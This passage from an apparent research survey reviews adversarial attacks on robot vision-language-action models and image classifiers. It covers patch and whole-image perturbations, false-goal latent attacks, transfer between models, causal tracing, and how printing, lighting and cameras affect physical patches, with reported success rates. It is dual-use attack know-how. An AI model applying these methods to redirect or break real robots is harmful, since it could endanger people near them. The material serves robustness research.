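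Tae and Lee's result seems to show the opposite. On π0, a patch optimised against only the first refinement step caused 99.8% of tasks to fail, while patches optimised against the first three or five steps caused 77.5% and 79.7% to fail. They found that the gradients for early and late steps partly oppose each other, so adding them weakens the search. Removing the conflicting parts raised the task failure rate for the five-step patch to 100%.

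The two studies don't contradict each other. In both, an objective that uses the intermediate steps does better than one aimed at the final movements. Pan and colleagues didn't test the first step alone, which might have worked even better. The attacks are also very different, since one computes a new change for each image and the other needs a single patch to work everywhere.

All of this took place in simulation. Pan and colleagues caution that a larger shift in the model's output does not measure collisions or physical harm, and that other flow-matching models may behave differently.

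### Whether digital results are the worst case for physical ones

Yan and colleagues call white-box access "the strongest digital threat" and use it to evaluate worst-case vulnerability. That is reasonable as long as the set of allowed perturbations stays the same, because an attacker with gradients can do everything an attacker without them can. A physical attack changes that set, so the white-box digital result is not necessarily an upper limit on what a printed pattern could do.

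Suppose that the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image each run from 0 to 1. One way to measure a change is its Euclidean size, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The largest possible sizes for a faint change at 4/255 and for a 50-by-50 patch are:

faint change: √150,528 × 4/255 ≈ 6.1

patch: √7,500 × 1 ≈ 86.6

The patch can be about 14 times as large by this measure, but it leaves 95% of the pixels unchanged. Neither attack's allowed set contains the other's, because a patch can't change the whole image and a faint change can't turn a dark area white. The worst result over one set therefore doesn't bound the worst result over the other. Raising ε until the faint set included every patch would mean allowing any image at all, which would make the test pointless.

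Which attack does more damage depends on where the model is sensitive. Suppose again that the output responds in strict proportion to each pixel value. A change at 4/255 moves every value by 1.6% of its range in the harmful direction, while a patch moves the values in its region by roughly half their range on average. The patch then does more damage if its region accounts for more than about 3% of the model's total sensitivity, or about 6% when the change is at 8/255. If sensitivity is spread evenly over the image, a patch covering 5% of it would do more damage than the 4/255 change but less than the 8/255 change.

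Ye and colleagues tested both kinds of change on the same models, with white-box access throughout. With TRACO, whole-image changes at 8/255 redirected a model called OFT to the attacker's task in 94.0% of attempts, and a model called FAST in 56.8%. With patches covering about 3.5% of the image, the figures were 19.2% for OFT and 58.8% for FAST. Random changes of either kind never redirected these two models. The tasks differed between the two settings, so the 94.0% and the 19.2% aren't directly comparable. Within each setting, however, both models faced the same tasks, and their order reversed. Someone who used the whole-image test to choose the model safer against patches would have chosen the wrong one. (Some of this may again reflect weak searches: an older attack had managed only 11.6% on FAST with whole-image changes.)

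Researchers who study physical attacks have long objected to modelling them as changes to the whole image. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) calls this unrealistic because a real object may fill only a small part of the picture, and *PBCAT* (2025) reports that researchers generally consider whole-image changes physically infeasible. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019), two standard defences held up better against the whole-image attacks they were designed for than against physical ones.

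Carlini and colleagues make the best case for the digital test. They accept that a model that resists small changes across the whole image may not resist realistic attacks, but consider it "almost certainly the case" that a model that fails the first test will also fail the second. The results by Ye and colleagues are consistent with this, since all five models on LIBERO were vulnerable to both kinds of change. A digital failure is therefore a serious warning sign, but it doesn't predict how often a printed pattern will succeed or which of two models will resist it better.

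Trinh and colleagues make a similar distinction. They use PGD as a worst-case diagnostic of how sensitive the visual part of a model is, and state that such attacks "are not calibrated models of physical adversarial patches or printed perturbations". They interpret failure under PGD as showing that the model's behaviour depends on small visual margins, not as evidence that the same change would work through a camera.

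An actual upper limit for patches has to cover everything a patch could contain. *CertVLA* (2026) provides one for VLAs, assuming the patch stays within a region of limited size. The method covers parts of the image with a fixed set of masks, chosen so that at least one mask hides the patch completely, and checks whether the resulting movements agree. When they do, a proof guarantees that the robot's movements are consistent with what the model would do with the patch hidden. The guarantee holds whatever the patch contains, so it doesn't depend on how good the attacker's search was.

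## Attacks aimed at a model's internal representation

When an attack on a robot's final movements succeeds, researchers can't tell from that alone which part of the model went wrong. An attack on the representation lets them measure separately whether the internal numbers moved as intended, whether the new numbers encode something false about the scene, whether the robot acts on them, and whether the task then fails. The study of LeWorldModel by Bhosikar and colleagues follows these steps furthest, partly because the planner uses only encoded images and predictions made from them.

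### A false goal for LeWorldModel

Bhosikar and colleagues first tested which changes to the Push-T scene matter most in latent space. Moving the block shifts the encoded point about three times as far as moving the pusher by the same distance. In pairs of unrelated scenes, copying only the block's position and angle from one to the other reproduced 99% of the average squared distance between them, while copying only the pusher's position reproduced 44%. (The figures sum to more than 100% because the effects aren't additive.) The planner uses this squared distance as its cost, so anyone who falsifies the block's encoded pose changes which plans score well.

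An attacker has to compute a separate change for each image, because no single "block direction" works for every encoded image. When the block shifts by 2 to 4 pixels, the encoded point moves in nearly the direction that a tiny shift would predict, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.93, but at 32 pixels the similarity is only 0.28. Within any one scene, however, the directions for the block and the pusher are close to perpendicular, so an attacker can falsify one object's position while leaving the other's largely unchanged.

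For the false scene, the researchers rendered the goal again with the block about 17 pixels away, roughly twice the error that the task tolerates. They encoded this picture and used the resulting point as the target of a projected gradient descent search:

minimise ( distance between encoded altered image and encoded false scene )², over all changes within the budget

The target is a scene that could really occur and that differs from the true one only in where the block is.

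The search minimises the remaining distance, so a small value would prove only that the search worked. The researchers therefore trained a separate small network, called a probe, to estimate the positions of the block and the pusher from LeWorldModel's 192 numbers. They trained it on unaltered images only, and the attack never used it. On new images, its median error was 1.2 pixels for the block and 2.3 for the pusher.

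At a budget of 4/255, the probe placed the block closer to the false position than to the true one in 73% of scenes. This rose to 98% at 8/255, compared with less than 1% for random noise of the same size. The standard is lenient, because any estimate past the halfway point counts. When the false position was 35 pixels away, the attack met it in only 24% of scenes at 4/255. The attack was also not perfectly selective. In the 17-pixel test, the pusher's estimated position drifted by about 6 pixels, which is more than the probe's usual error.

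The last step was to run the planner with the altered goal image, leaving the live camera images alone:

| Goal image | Squared latent distance closed | Planning success |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0% | 87.0% |
| Altered, 2/255 | 52% | 62.0% |
| Altered, 4/255 | 86% | 32.3% |
| Altered, 8/255 | 97% | 21.3% |
| Altered, 16/255 | 99% | 19.0% |
| The false scene itself | 100% | 18.3% |

Success falls as the encoded goal approaches the false one. In the bottom row, the planner receives the false scene undisguised, so its result estimates how much damage a wrong goal of this kind can do. A change at 4/255 causes about 80% of that damage. Two controls rule out simpler explanations. Random noise at 8/255 left success at 87.7%, and a newly rendered picture of the true goal left it at 85.3%.

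The robot also failed in the direction the attacker had chosen. The share of episodes in which the block ended closer to the false goal than to the true one rose from 6% at 1/255 to 65% at 8/255. The predictor and planner were working as usual, but towards the wrong point. The researchers couldn't have told this apart from a broken planner if they had measured only the fall to 32%.

Altering the live camera images instead of the goal image was about as damaging (35.3% success at 4/255). LeWorldModel's built-in runtime monitor compares predicted representations with the ones that follow, so it can't detect a false goal image, which the model never predicts.

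This digital attack needs not only the encoder's weights but also a way to produce a convincing picture of the false scene.

### Why the same attack did less harm on the Cube task

Bhosikar and colleagues repeated the goal-image attack on LeWorldModel's three other standard tasks. At 8/255, success fell from 86.0% to 30.0% on Two-Room, where the planner controls an agent's position, and from 61.2% to 26.0% on Reacher, where it controls a two-jointed arm. On Cube, where a robot moves a cube to a goal position, success fell only from 70.0% to 53.2%. Yet the attack closed 97% of the latent distance on Cube, the same share as on Push-T.

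The task itself mostly explains this result. In 73.2% of the Cube episodes, the cube started within the permitted distance of the goal, compared with fewer than 9% of episodes on each of the other tasks. In the 67 episodes where the cube did have to move, the planner succeeded only 38.8% of the time without the attack, so there was little success for the attack to reduce. With the attack, it succeeded 28.4% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for that drop includes zero.

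Showing the planner the false goal openly gave much the same result, 55.6% over all Cube episodes. The disguised goal was thus as harmful as an openly wrong one, and the benchmark simply doesn't penalise a wrong goal very much. Someone who looked only at the success rates might have concluded that Cube's encoder was more robust. (One step of the chain is weaker here. The researchers used a probe to confirm the false reading on Push-T and Reacher, but on Cube the evidence is the latent distance that the attack itself minimised.)

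They conclude that a false reading is "necessary but not sufficient" for catastrophic failure. The Cube result supports only "not sufficient". The altered goal image can affect the plan only through the encoder, so the attack has to change the encoded goal. But this doesn't show that the change must be a false position, and the study's own results on Reacher suggest that it need not be.

### How an unrealistic target image can invent a failure

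To create false scenes for Reacher, the researchers first tried a separate copy of the simulator's renderer, which drew the chequered floor slightly shifted from its position in the training images. The floor is irrelevant to the task, but the shift strongly affected the encoder. Rendering a goal again with the arm in exactly the same pose moved the encoded point by a squared distance of 223, while actually moving the arm by 23 degrees moved it by only 193. On the other three tasks, rendering the same goal again moved the point by 0.34 or less.

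They then used these newly rendered pictures as goals, with no attack and no change to the arm. Planning success fell from 56.0% to 27.3%. If they had used the renderer to make their false scenes, they would have blamed a misplaced arm for a failure caused mostly by the floor.

The faulty renderer could also make the model look less vulnerable than it was. At 8/255, the attack closed only 60% of the latent distance when both the original image and the target came from the renderer, but 82% when they were real frames from the dataset. For the reported results, Bhosikar and colleagues therefore took each Reacher target from a real frame that showed the arm in a different position in the same episode. With these targets, the probe's estimate of the arm's pose was off by about 20 degrees at 8/255, while the task tolerates an error of 2.9 degrees.

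Researchers call an image like the shifted-floor picture "off-manifold", meaning that it lies outside the range of images the encoder learned from. A simple check exposed this by producing the target picture in the usual way, but with the object left where it was, and testing whether the planner still succeeded. Bhosikar and colleagues attribute the fall to 27.3% to the rendering and not to a wrongly encoded arm. If they are right, a false reading of the object is not necessary for the planner to fail badly.

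### Why a shift in one model might carry over to another

Attackers who lack the victim's gradients have to optimise on a surrogate model and hope that the result transfers. *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains why patches aimed at movements tend to transfer badly. Some VLAs choose movements from a set of fixed sizes and others produce decimal numbers, so a patch tuned to one model's action head exploits details that another model may not have. Models may have more in common in how they process images.

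UPA-RFAS, the attack that Hui Lu and colleagues present in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, relies on this. Its main objective is to change the features that come out of the surrogate's encoder and projector. Further terms draw the language model's attention to the patch and make the patch's features match words that don't fit the instruction. To explain why the change should transfer, the researchers assume that the features of the two models are linearly related:

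target features = surrogate features × A + remainder

A is a fixed matrix, the same for every image. The remainder is whatever A doesn't capture, and they assume that adding a patch changes it by at most some amount r. Subtracting the equation for the clean image from the one for the patched image gives:

target shift = surrogate shift × A + change in remainder

A matrix can shrink some directions more than others. Let s be the factor for the direction it shrinks most (the matrix's smallest singular value). The first term on the right is then at least s times as large as the surrogate shift, and the change in the remainder can cancel at most r of it:

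size of target shift ≥ s × size of surrogate shift − r

With a surrogate shift of 10, s = 0.5 and r = 2, the target's features must shift by at least 3. With s = 0.1 instead, the bound is −1, which is uninformative because the size of a shift can't be negative.

The derivation is correct and gives a reason why patches could transfer, but it can't be used to estimate how well, because Hui Lu and colleagues give no values for s and r. For two models they don't name, they report that a linear map accounted for about 65% of the variation in one model's features (R² ≈ 0.654) and that the best-matching directions correlated almost perfectly. However, s depends on the worst-matching direction. If A erases even a single direction, s is zero and the bound gives no guarantee for any patch. The other 35% of the variation belongs to the remainder and may make r large.

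The transfer experiments are more informative. These are success rates in the LIBERO simulator for patches made on OpenVLA with simulated images. "Best earlier patch" is the most damaging of the patches with movement-based objectives that the researchers tested for comparison:

| Model tested | No patch | UPA-RFAS | Best earlier patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all four suites | 98.25% | 5.75% | 41.25% |
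| OpenVLA-OFT, a separate model for each suite | 97.0% | 43.5% | 60.75% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 86.0% | 88.5% |

The new objective brings no advantage on OpenVLA itself. It helps on OpenVLA-OFT, which Kim and colleagues derived from OpenVLA, and most clearly on the version adapted to all four suites in a single training run. Very little of the effect remains on π0, which differs from OpenVLA in architecture, training data and action head.

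Even the six points on π0 may overstate the transfer. Each figure for π0 rests on 400 attempts, so UPA-RFAS caused 24 more failures than no patch and 10 more than the best earlier patch, and a difference of 10 could easily be chance. The results for π0 don't include a patch with random content. On OpenVLA, such a patch lowered success by 4.8 points just by being there. (A UPA-RFAS patch made from recordings of real robots did slightly better on π0, bringing success down to 83.5%.)

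The pattern loosely fits the linear argument, because less closely related models should have a smaller s or a larger r. A proper test would measure s and r for each pair of models and check whether transfer declines as s falls or r rises.

Hui Lu and colleagues also removed parts of the objective, separately and together, using the patch made from real recordings and the separate OpenVLA-OFT models. Task success was 61.5% under the full attack, 64.0% without the term that rewards a large shift in the features, 70.75% without the term that mainly controls the shift's direction, and 85.75% without both. Changing the features clearly matters, but the bound is about the size of the shift, and the term for size contributed much less than the term for direction.

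### A patch that imitates the robot's arm

Fu and colleagues chose a narrower internal target, the way a VLA encodes the robot's own arm. Their patch weakens the features where the arm appears in the image and gives the patch features like those of an arm. They optimised it on an OpenVLA model trained for one LIBERO suite and tried it on eleven others. These are average failure rates, so higher numbers mean a more damaging patch:

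| Patch | Other OpenVLA models (3) | UniVLA (4) | CronusVLA (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random content | 34% | 7% | 10% |
| Picture of a robot arm | 45% | 10% | 10% |
| Action-discrepancy patch | 96% | 18% | 13% |
| VLA-Hijack | 100% | 74% | 21% |

The action-discrepancy patch, whose objective is defined in terms of movements, transfers well only to other OpenVLA models. The VLA-Hijack patch also makes UniVLA fail most of the time, though the failure rate ranges from 25% to 100% across four versions of that architecture. It does only modestly better than random content against CronusVLA. Targeting the internal representation improved transfer here, but the resulting patch doesn't work on every model.

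Fu and colleagues go further, arguing that every VLA has to locate its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement, and that their patch exploits this shared step. As evidence, they present maps of the encoder's attention and note that optimised patches come to look like robot parts. Neither measures where the model encodes the arm, which a probe like the one for LeWorldModel could do. If models mistook anything arm-like for the robot, a plain picture of an arm should also do some damage, but on UniVLA and CronusVLA it was hardly more damaging than random content. It is still uncertain why the attack transfers.

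Nor is the representation always the better target: against π0.5, Tae and Lee's patch aimed at the encoded image did worse than random content.

### Restoring internal states to find a cause

An attack changes thousands of a model's internal values at once. If the values for one word or image region change a great deal whenever the robot goes wrong, those changes may cause the error, or they may be a side effect of a change elsewhere that causes it. Observation alone can't show which, however strong the correlation.

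Activation patching can, because it changes one internal value and keeps everything else the same. (The name has nothing to do with adversarial patches.) *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Run the model on the clean input and store its internal values.
2. Run it on the corrupted input and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted input again, but replace the value at one chosen place with the stored clean one.

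effect = output measure with the clean value restored − output measure in the corrupted run

If the output returns to normal, the value at that place was carrying the error. The drawback is that each place tested requires another full run of the model.

*Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to π0.5. The attack changes the written instruction but not the image. Changing a few characters, for example by misspelling "stove" in "put the bowl on the stove", makes the robot put the bowl on the plate, although the instruction doesn't contain the word "plate". In simulation, the attack worked in 97.5% of the episodes in which π0.5 could do both tasks when given unaltered instructions.

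The model splits the misspelled word into several pieces and keeps a separate internal state for each piece at each layer. Puthumanaillam and colleagues restored these states one at a time and checked whether the robot's first movements still resembled those for the plate. Restoring states for the misspelled destination removed the resemblance, while restoring states for "put" or "bowl" had little effect.

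The second result makes the evidence convincing. Every run used the same camera image, model weights and misspelled instruction, so only the restored state can explain a difference. Restoring other words' states had so little effect that the correction can't be a general benefit of putting clean values back. Comparing clean and attacked states without intervening would have shown everything that changed, but not which changes mattered.

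However, the trace covers only one fixed observation and the first movements, averaged over ten random seeds, so it doesn't establish that the robot would have gone on to put the bowl on the stove. A cruder intervention gave a consistent result. Correcting the spelling before the instruction reached π0.5 cut the attack's success on one LIBERO suite from 95.1% to 31.8%.

In *SteerTrace*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the same logic to an image attack on eight world action models. For each model, they computed a single faint change (4/255) and added it to every camera image in every task. This change pushes one component of the robot's movement towards a value the attacker chooses. On the three models tested on LIBERO with both the attack and random noise of the same size, the attack cut the success rate from at least 94% to 0%, while the noise left it between 52% and 99%.

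In five of the eight, the part of the model that produces movements uses the predicted future scene as well as the current image. The attack could therefore reach the movements by either route. Dai and colleagues tested each route in two ways. Putting clean values into the attacked run tests whether the route is necessary for the effect. Putting attacked values into a clean run tests whether it is sufficient. The table gives the share of the attack's effect on the movement that each intervention removed or reproduced in three of the models:

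| Model | Removed by restoring the predicted future | Removed by restoring the current image | Reproduced by inserting the attacked future |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWAM-ASV | 94% | 10% | 90% |
| FastWAM-Joint | 64% | 47% | 53% |
| OpenWAM-MUT | 61% | 76% | 24% |

In OpenWAM-ASV, the predicted future alone accounts for nearly all of the attack's effect. In OpenWAM-MUT, restoring the clean predicted future removes most of the effect, but inserting the attacked one into a clean run reproduces only a quarter of it. The attack on OpenWAM-MUT therefore depends on both routes together, and a researcher who ran only the restoration test would overestimate the role of the predicted future.

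The route can also change with the attacker's objective. Dai and colleagues made a second version of the attack that also had to keep the predicted future close to normal. With this version, restoring the predicted future in FastWAM-Joint removed only 12% of the effect, while restoring the current image removed 99%. A causal trace identifies how one attack works on one model, and a differently optimised attack on the same model may take another route.

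Their results also show that the size of an internal change can be misleading. Restoring the neurons whose values changed most, which would be the obvious candidates in a correlational study, removed far less of the effect than restoring an equal number chosen by their estimated influence on the movement. In six models, restoring the second group removed 72% to 96% of the effect, although it made up only 0.36% of the neurons in the layers examined.

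They found the same for directions in latent space. The direction that held most of the internal shift accounted for 41% to 66% of its squared size, but on its own reproduced at most 7% of the effect. The next fifteen directions together held only 11% to 18%, yet removing them cancelled 96% to 99% of the effect in seven of the eight models, and 73% in the eighth. Removing fifteen random directions cancelled at most 39%. (All these percentages describe the robot's commands, not completed tasks.)

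Even if s and r were known and favourable, the bound behind UPA-RFAS would guarantee only a large shift in the other model's features. The other robot may still move almost normally if that shift misses the few directions that its movements depend on.

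## What printing, lighting and cameras do to an attack

An attacker who edits image data chooses the exact numbers that enter the encoder. With a printed pattern, the printer, light, viewpoint, lens, sensor and the software that prepares the image for the model can all alter the pattern before it reaches the encoder. A pattern that would push the model's representation in a damaging direction is harmless if these changes remove it first.

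Most of the evidence on how printing, lighting and cameras affect attacks comes from computer vision rather than robotics. The studies below test whether a model correctly names, finds or outlines an object in a photograph or rendered image. None of them uses the model's output to control a robot, so they can't show how often a robot would fail its task.

### How each stage changes a pattern

| Stage | Effect on the pattern |
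|---|---|
| Printing | Replaces colours the printer can't produce with ones it can |
| Surface | Gloss lays a white reflection over part of the pattern; folds bend it |
| Light | Dim light weakens the contrast, coloured light shifts the hues, and shadows split the pattern |
| Distance | Leaves fewer camera pixels for the pattern, so fine detail merges |
| Angle | Squeezes the pattern in one direction |
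| Blur from focus or motion | Mixes neighbouring points |
| Sensor noise | Adds random errors that can swamp faint differences |
| Exposure | Turns very bright areas uniformly white and very dark ones uniformly black |
| Compression | Discards fine detail and small colour differences to save space |
| Resizing | Merges pixels to fit the model's input size |

Several of these stages average neighbouring pixels, which weakens fine detail the most. Suppose an attacker alternately adds and subtracts 4 along a row of pixels whose value is 120, giving 124, 116, 124, 116. If software then halves the image's width by averaging pairs, both pairs come to 120 and the change disappears. Adding 4 to every pixel in a broad region gives averages of 124, so that change survives in full. Stripes three pixels wide lose part of their strength, because +4, +4, +4, −4, −4, −4 averages to +4, 0, −4. All three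 changes have the same perturbation budget, 4/255, so the budget can't be used to predict which will reach the model.

Averaging can be much stronger than this. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) studied printed stickers on vehicles viewed from almost directly overhead in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. At the image resolution they designed for, a 2-metre-wide sticker spans about 36 pixels. They drew it as a grid of 256 by 256 dots, so each pixel averages about 7 by 7 dots. In their simulations, a sticker made one model miss 69.1% of the vehicles it could otherwise outline when the camera was 19 to 30 metres up, but only 3.6% when it was 50 to 63 metres up.

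### Photographed prints and the first objection

The first test of whether faint changes survive a camera was *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016). They altered images digitally, printed them on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone and gave the cropped photographs to an image classifier. They held the phone roughly straight on, in ordinary indoor light, and did nothing to help the changes survive. These are the classifier's accuracies at a budget of 16/255, with 102 randomly chosen images per attack:

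| Attack | Accuracy, digital images | Accuracy, photographs | Attacks destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Repeated steps away from the correct label | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely label | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The last column is the destruction rate. It is the share of images that the classifier got right again in the photographs, out of those it got right before the attack and wrong after it. The classifier's accuracy on photographs of unaltered images was 71% to 80%, so the attack still had some effect in every row.

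The order of the attacks reversed in the photographs, where the most damaging digital attack did the least damage and the crude single-step attack lost almost none of its effect. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated steps produce subtler changes, which the camera is more likely to destroy. Choosing images on which the digital attack had succeeded with high confidence helped only the single-step attack, whose destruction rate fell from 12.5% to 5.1%. For the attack that takes repeated steps away from the correct label, the rate rose from 40.4% to 60.0%.

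They also applied some of the distortions separately, in software, to 1,000 images. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed less than 5% of the first two kinds of attack and less than 20% of the third. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80–90% of the repeated-step attacks.

*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Jiajun Lu, Sibai and colleagues, July 2017) objected that these tests held the camera almost still. A car approaching a stop sign photographs it from many distances and angles. If a pattern works at only a few of them, the car can take a majority vote over the frames and still stop.

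They tested this on YOLO, a detector, which has to find objects in a scene as well as name them. At half a metre, YOLO found 65% of small printed stop signs without an attack and 29% with one. At 1.5 metres, the figures were 28% and 27%. The attack no longer had any visible effect at that distance, but YOLO was already missing most of the unaltered signs, so the attack had little room to reduce detection further. They also attached larger prints, still smaller than a stop sign, to a real one and drove a car towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO misidentified one altered sign, in two frames, and otherwise treated altered and unaltered signs alike.

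Attacks don't always weaken with distance. When Jiajun Lu and colleagues attacked a sign classifier with a single gradient step, recognition of the altered signs fell from 47% at half a metre to 7% at 1.5 metres, while recognition of unaltered signs fell from 67% to 30%. Relative to the unaltered signs, the attack was stronger at the longer distance, probably because its pattern was coarser. They concluded that a pattern tends to work best at one particular distance.

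They had not optimised any of their attacks for more than one view. They acknowledged this and asked whether anyone could construct a pattern that works under most viewing conditions. They expected that constructing one would reveal a good deal about how networks represent patterns internally.

### Optimising for many viewing conditions at once

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered the question with a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Instead of optimising a pattern for one image, the attacker simulates many viewing conditions and optimises the average result:

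maximise the average over t of [ log P ( target label, given t ( pattern ) ) − λ × distance ( t ( pattern ), t ( original ) ) ]

t is one randomly drawn condition, such as a particular rotation, distance and brightness, and t(pattern) is the resulting image. P is the probability the classifier assigns to the label the attacker wants. The second term penalises visible changes, and λ sets how heavily. At each optimisation step, the attacker draws a new batch of conditions, computes the gradient through each simulated view and averages the gradients. To attack a robot, the attacker could replace the label's probability with a measure of error in the robot's movement.

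Suppose three distances are equally likely. Pattern A gives the target label a probability of 0.99 at one of them and 0.01 at the other two. Pattern B gives it 0.6 at all three. Ignoring the penalty, A's average log-probability is about −3.07 and B's is about −0.51, so B scores higher under EOT, even though A would do better than B in any test at A's best distance.

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with surface colours optimised in this way, simulating different poses, camera noise, lighting and printing errors. They photographed each object 100 times from various viewpoints. A standard classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of its photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59%. It identified the turtle correctly in 2% and the baseball in 10%. Without the optimised colours, the classifier recognised both objects every time. These results refuted the idea that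 changing viewpoints always defeat a printed attack.

Athalye and colleagues found that making an attack robust to a wider range of conditions generally requires a more visible change. A pattern that must work everywhere is also weaker in any one place. Shrestha and colleagues tested stickers with no colour restrictions on 24 simulated images. When they optimised a separate sticker for each image, a segmentation model (which labels every pixel) missed the vehicle in all 24. A single sticker for all vehicles succeeded in 58.3%. Digital attacks that recompute the change for every frame avoid this trade-off, but a printed sticker can't be changed between frames.

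### Stop signs and printable colours

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, criticised EOT for relying only on simulated distortions, which may miss real physical effects. They optimised over both simulated distortions and real photographs of road signs taken at different distances, angles and light levels. Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a classifier they had trained classify it as a speed limit sign in every stationary test image and in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car.

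To allow for printing, they included a non-printability score, which another group had introduced in 2016 for patterns on spectacle frames:

score = sum over the pattern's colours of [ product over the printable colours of | pattern colour − printable colour | ]

The bars stand for the distance between two colours. If shades of grey run from 0 to 1 and the printer can produce 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a colour of 0.5 scores zero because one factor in the product is zero. A colour of 0.7 scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024. Adding the score to a loss that the attacker minimises pulls the pattern's colours towards printable ones. The score is only as accurate as the list of printable colours, but Shrestha and colleagues note that studies typically use a generic list without measuring the printer.

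Eykholt and colleagues attacked classifiers that worked on images cropped to the sign, and stated that detectors were outside their scope. In October 2017, the group that had raised the objection replied with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. According to the history in *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), the reply showed that leading detectors still recognised signs altered by Eykholt and colleagues' method. Two months later, three members of the same group reversed their position. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017), Jiajun Lu, Sibai and Fabry made physical objects that misled both YOLO and another standard detector, though they needed large changes.

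The sceptics were right about the attacks they tested. Their own attacks in July were each designed for a single view, and the signs they tested in October were designed to fool classifiers, not detectors. They also suggested that physical attacks might turn out to be a curiosity with little practical impact, which proved wrong before the year ended.

Even faint changes can survive printing if the optimisation accounts for it. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the photographed-print experiment with budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. Ordinary gradient attacks failed because printing destroyed the changes. Many of Kurakin and colleagues' changes had survived, so the outcome probably depends on the equipment and the model. When the attack instead computed its loss from the model's predictions on the physical images, accuracy on the photographs fell to zero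 in many cases. Those changes did poorly as digital images, so a purely digital test would have underrated them.

### Testing a patch in a reconstructed scene

EOT improves an attack's average performance over a chosen set of simulated conditions. It doesn't guarantee success in each of those conditions, in conditions outside the simulated range, or against effects the simulation leaves out. Athalye and colleagues acknowledged that the true range of conditions can only be approximated. Their method worked on two objects because the approximation was good enough for those objects.

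Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, measured how good such approximations are. They photographed a real scene from many viewpoints and used the photographs to build a 3D model of it that software can render from new positions. They optimised a patch from a single view, attached it to the object's surface in the 3D model and moved the virtual camera. To check the results, they printed the same patches, put them on the real objects in seven scenes and took about 300 photographs per scene. They also tested the cheaper method of transforming a flat picture of the patch and pasting it into each view. These are the success rates against a classifier:

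| Distance and viewing angle | Printed patch | Flat overlay | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m, over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m, over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m, under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| All photographs | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

From close up and at a steep angle, the flat overlay predicted success in most views, while the printed patch almost never worked. The overlay had kept an appearance close to the front view, which a patch fixed to a surface loses. Steep angles don't always protect the model, though. From 1 to 3 metres, the printed patch succeeded in two-thirds of the photographs taken at more than 45°. (With only seven scenes, the rows may differ in which objects and patches they contain.)

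Yuan and Zhang report 99.3% consistency between AdvScene and the photographs, but that figure compares only the two overall averages, in which errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Beyond 3 metres, AdvScene overestimated the patch's success by about 15 to 17 percentage points, so Yuan and Zhang limited their later conclusions to shorter distances.

They then used 59 reconstructed scenes to compare ways of making a patch. Patches made without EOT barely worked away from the view they were made for. EOT with strong changes of viewpoint and scale considerably widened the range over which patches worked, and still stronger changes added little. Simulating only blur, noise and compression, or only a camera's loss of resolution, left success close to zero across most views.

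In these tests, favouring printable colours through the non-printability score barely changed the attack's performance. The comparison used only rendered patches, so the score may still help when patches are printed. Yuan and Zhang also list factors they didn't test, including changing light, shadows, weather, motion blur, printing flaws and reflections.

### Colours measured from a real printer

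Shrestha and colleagues (September 2026) printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and found that the printed colours were about 46% less saturated than the requested ones. They then optimised two stickers under the same conditions except for the available colours, using evenly spaced digital colours for one and the measured printed colours for the other. They repeated each optimisation three times and pasted the resulting stickers into 2,534 simulated views of three vehicles.

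An attack counted as successful if a model found the vehicle without the sticker but not with it. As a matched control, they used an unoptimised sticker of the same size. The table gives average success rates for some of the models on which the two stickers clearly differed:

| Model | Digital colours | Measured colours | Unoptimised sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3 (segmentation) | 65.5% | 77.5% | 17.3% |
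| SegFormer-B0 (segmentation) | 10.6% | 14.7% | 0.1% |
| SegFormer-B2 (segmentation) | 1.2% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| CLIPSeg, asked for "a car" (segmentation) | 55.3% | 43.4% | 32.6% |
| FCOS (detector) | 6.6% | 5.6% | 4.9% |
| YOLOv8n (detector) | 6.2% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

The first three models are "closed-set", meaning they choose from a fixed list of categories. The study tested six closed-set models. Measured colours raised attack success on three of them and made no clear difference on the other three. Measured colours lowered success on CLIPSeg, which searches for whatever the user names in words, and on two of the four detectors. The largest gain, on DeepLabv3, is harder to interpret because that model found only 27% of the vehicles even without a sticker.

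Printable colours could strengthen an attack because the measured colours are not a subset of the digital ones, so either list could happen to suit a given model. Shrestha and colleagues suspected that having fewer or duller colours helped, but neither explanation held up when they tested eleven further stickers. Three random sets of colours that matched the measured set in number, lightness and saturation gave success rates from 3.5% to 13.6% on the same model. Why particular hues matter remains unknown. All these rates come from simulation, so they show which colours make a stronger pattern but not whether printing strengthens an attack.

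Against the detectors, much of the apparent success came from having any sticker on the vehicle. The unoptimised sticker succeeded 38% to 92% as often as the measured-colour sticker, depending on the detector.

### What no successes in 21 tests can establish

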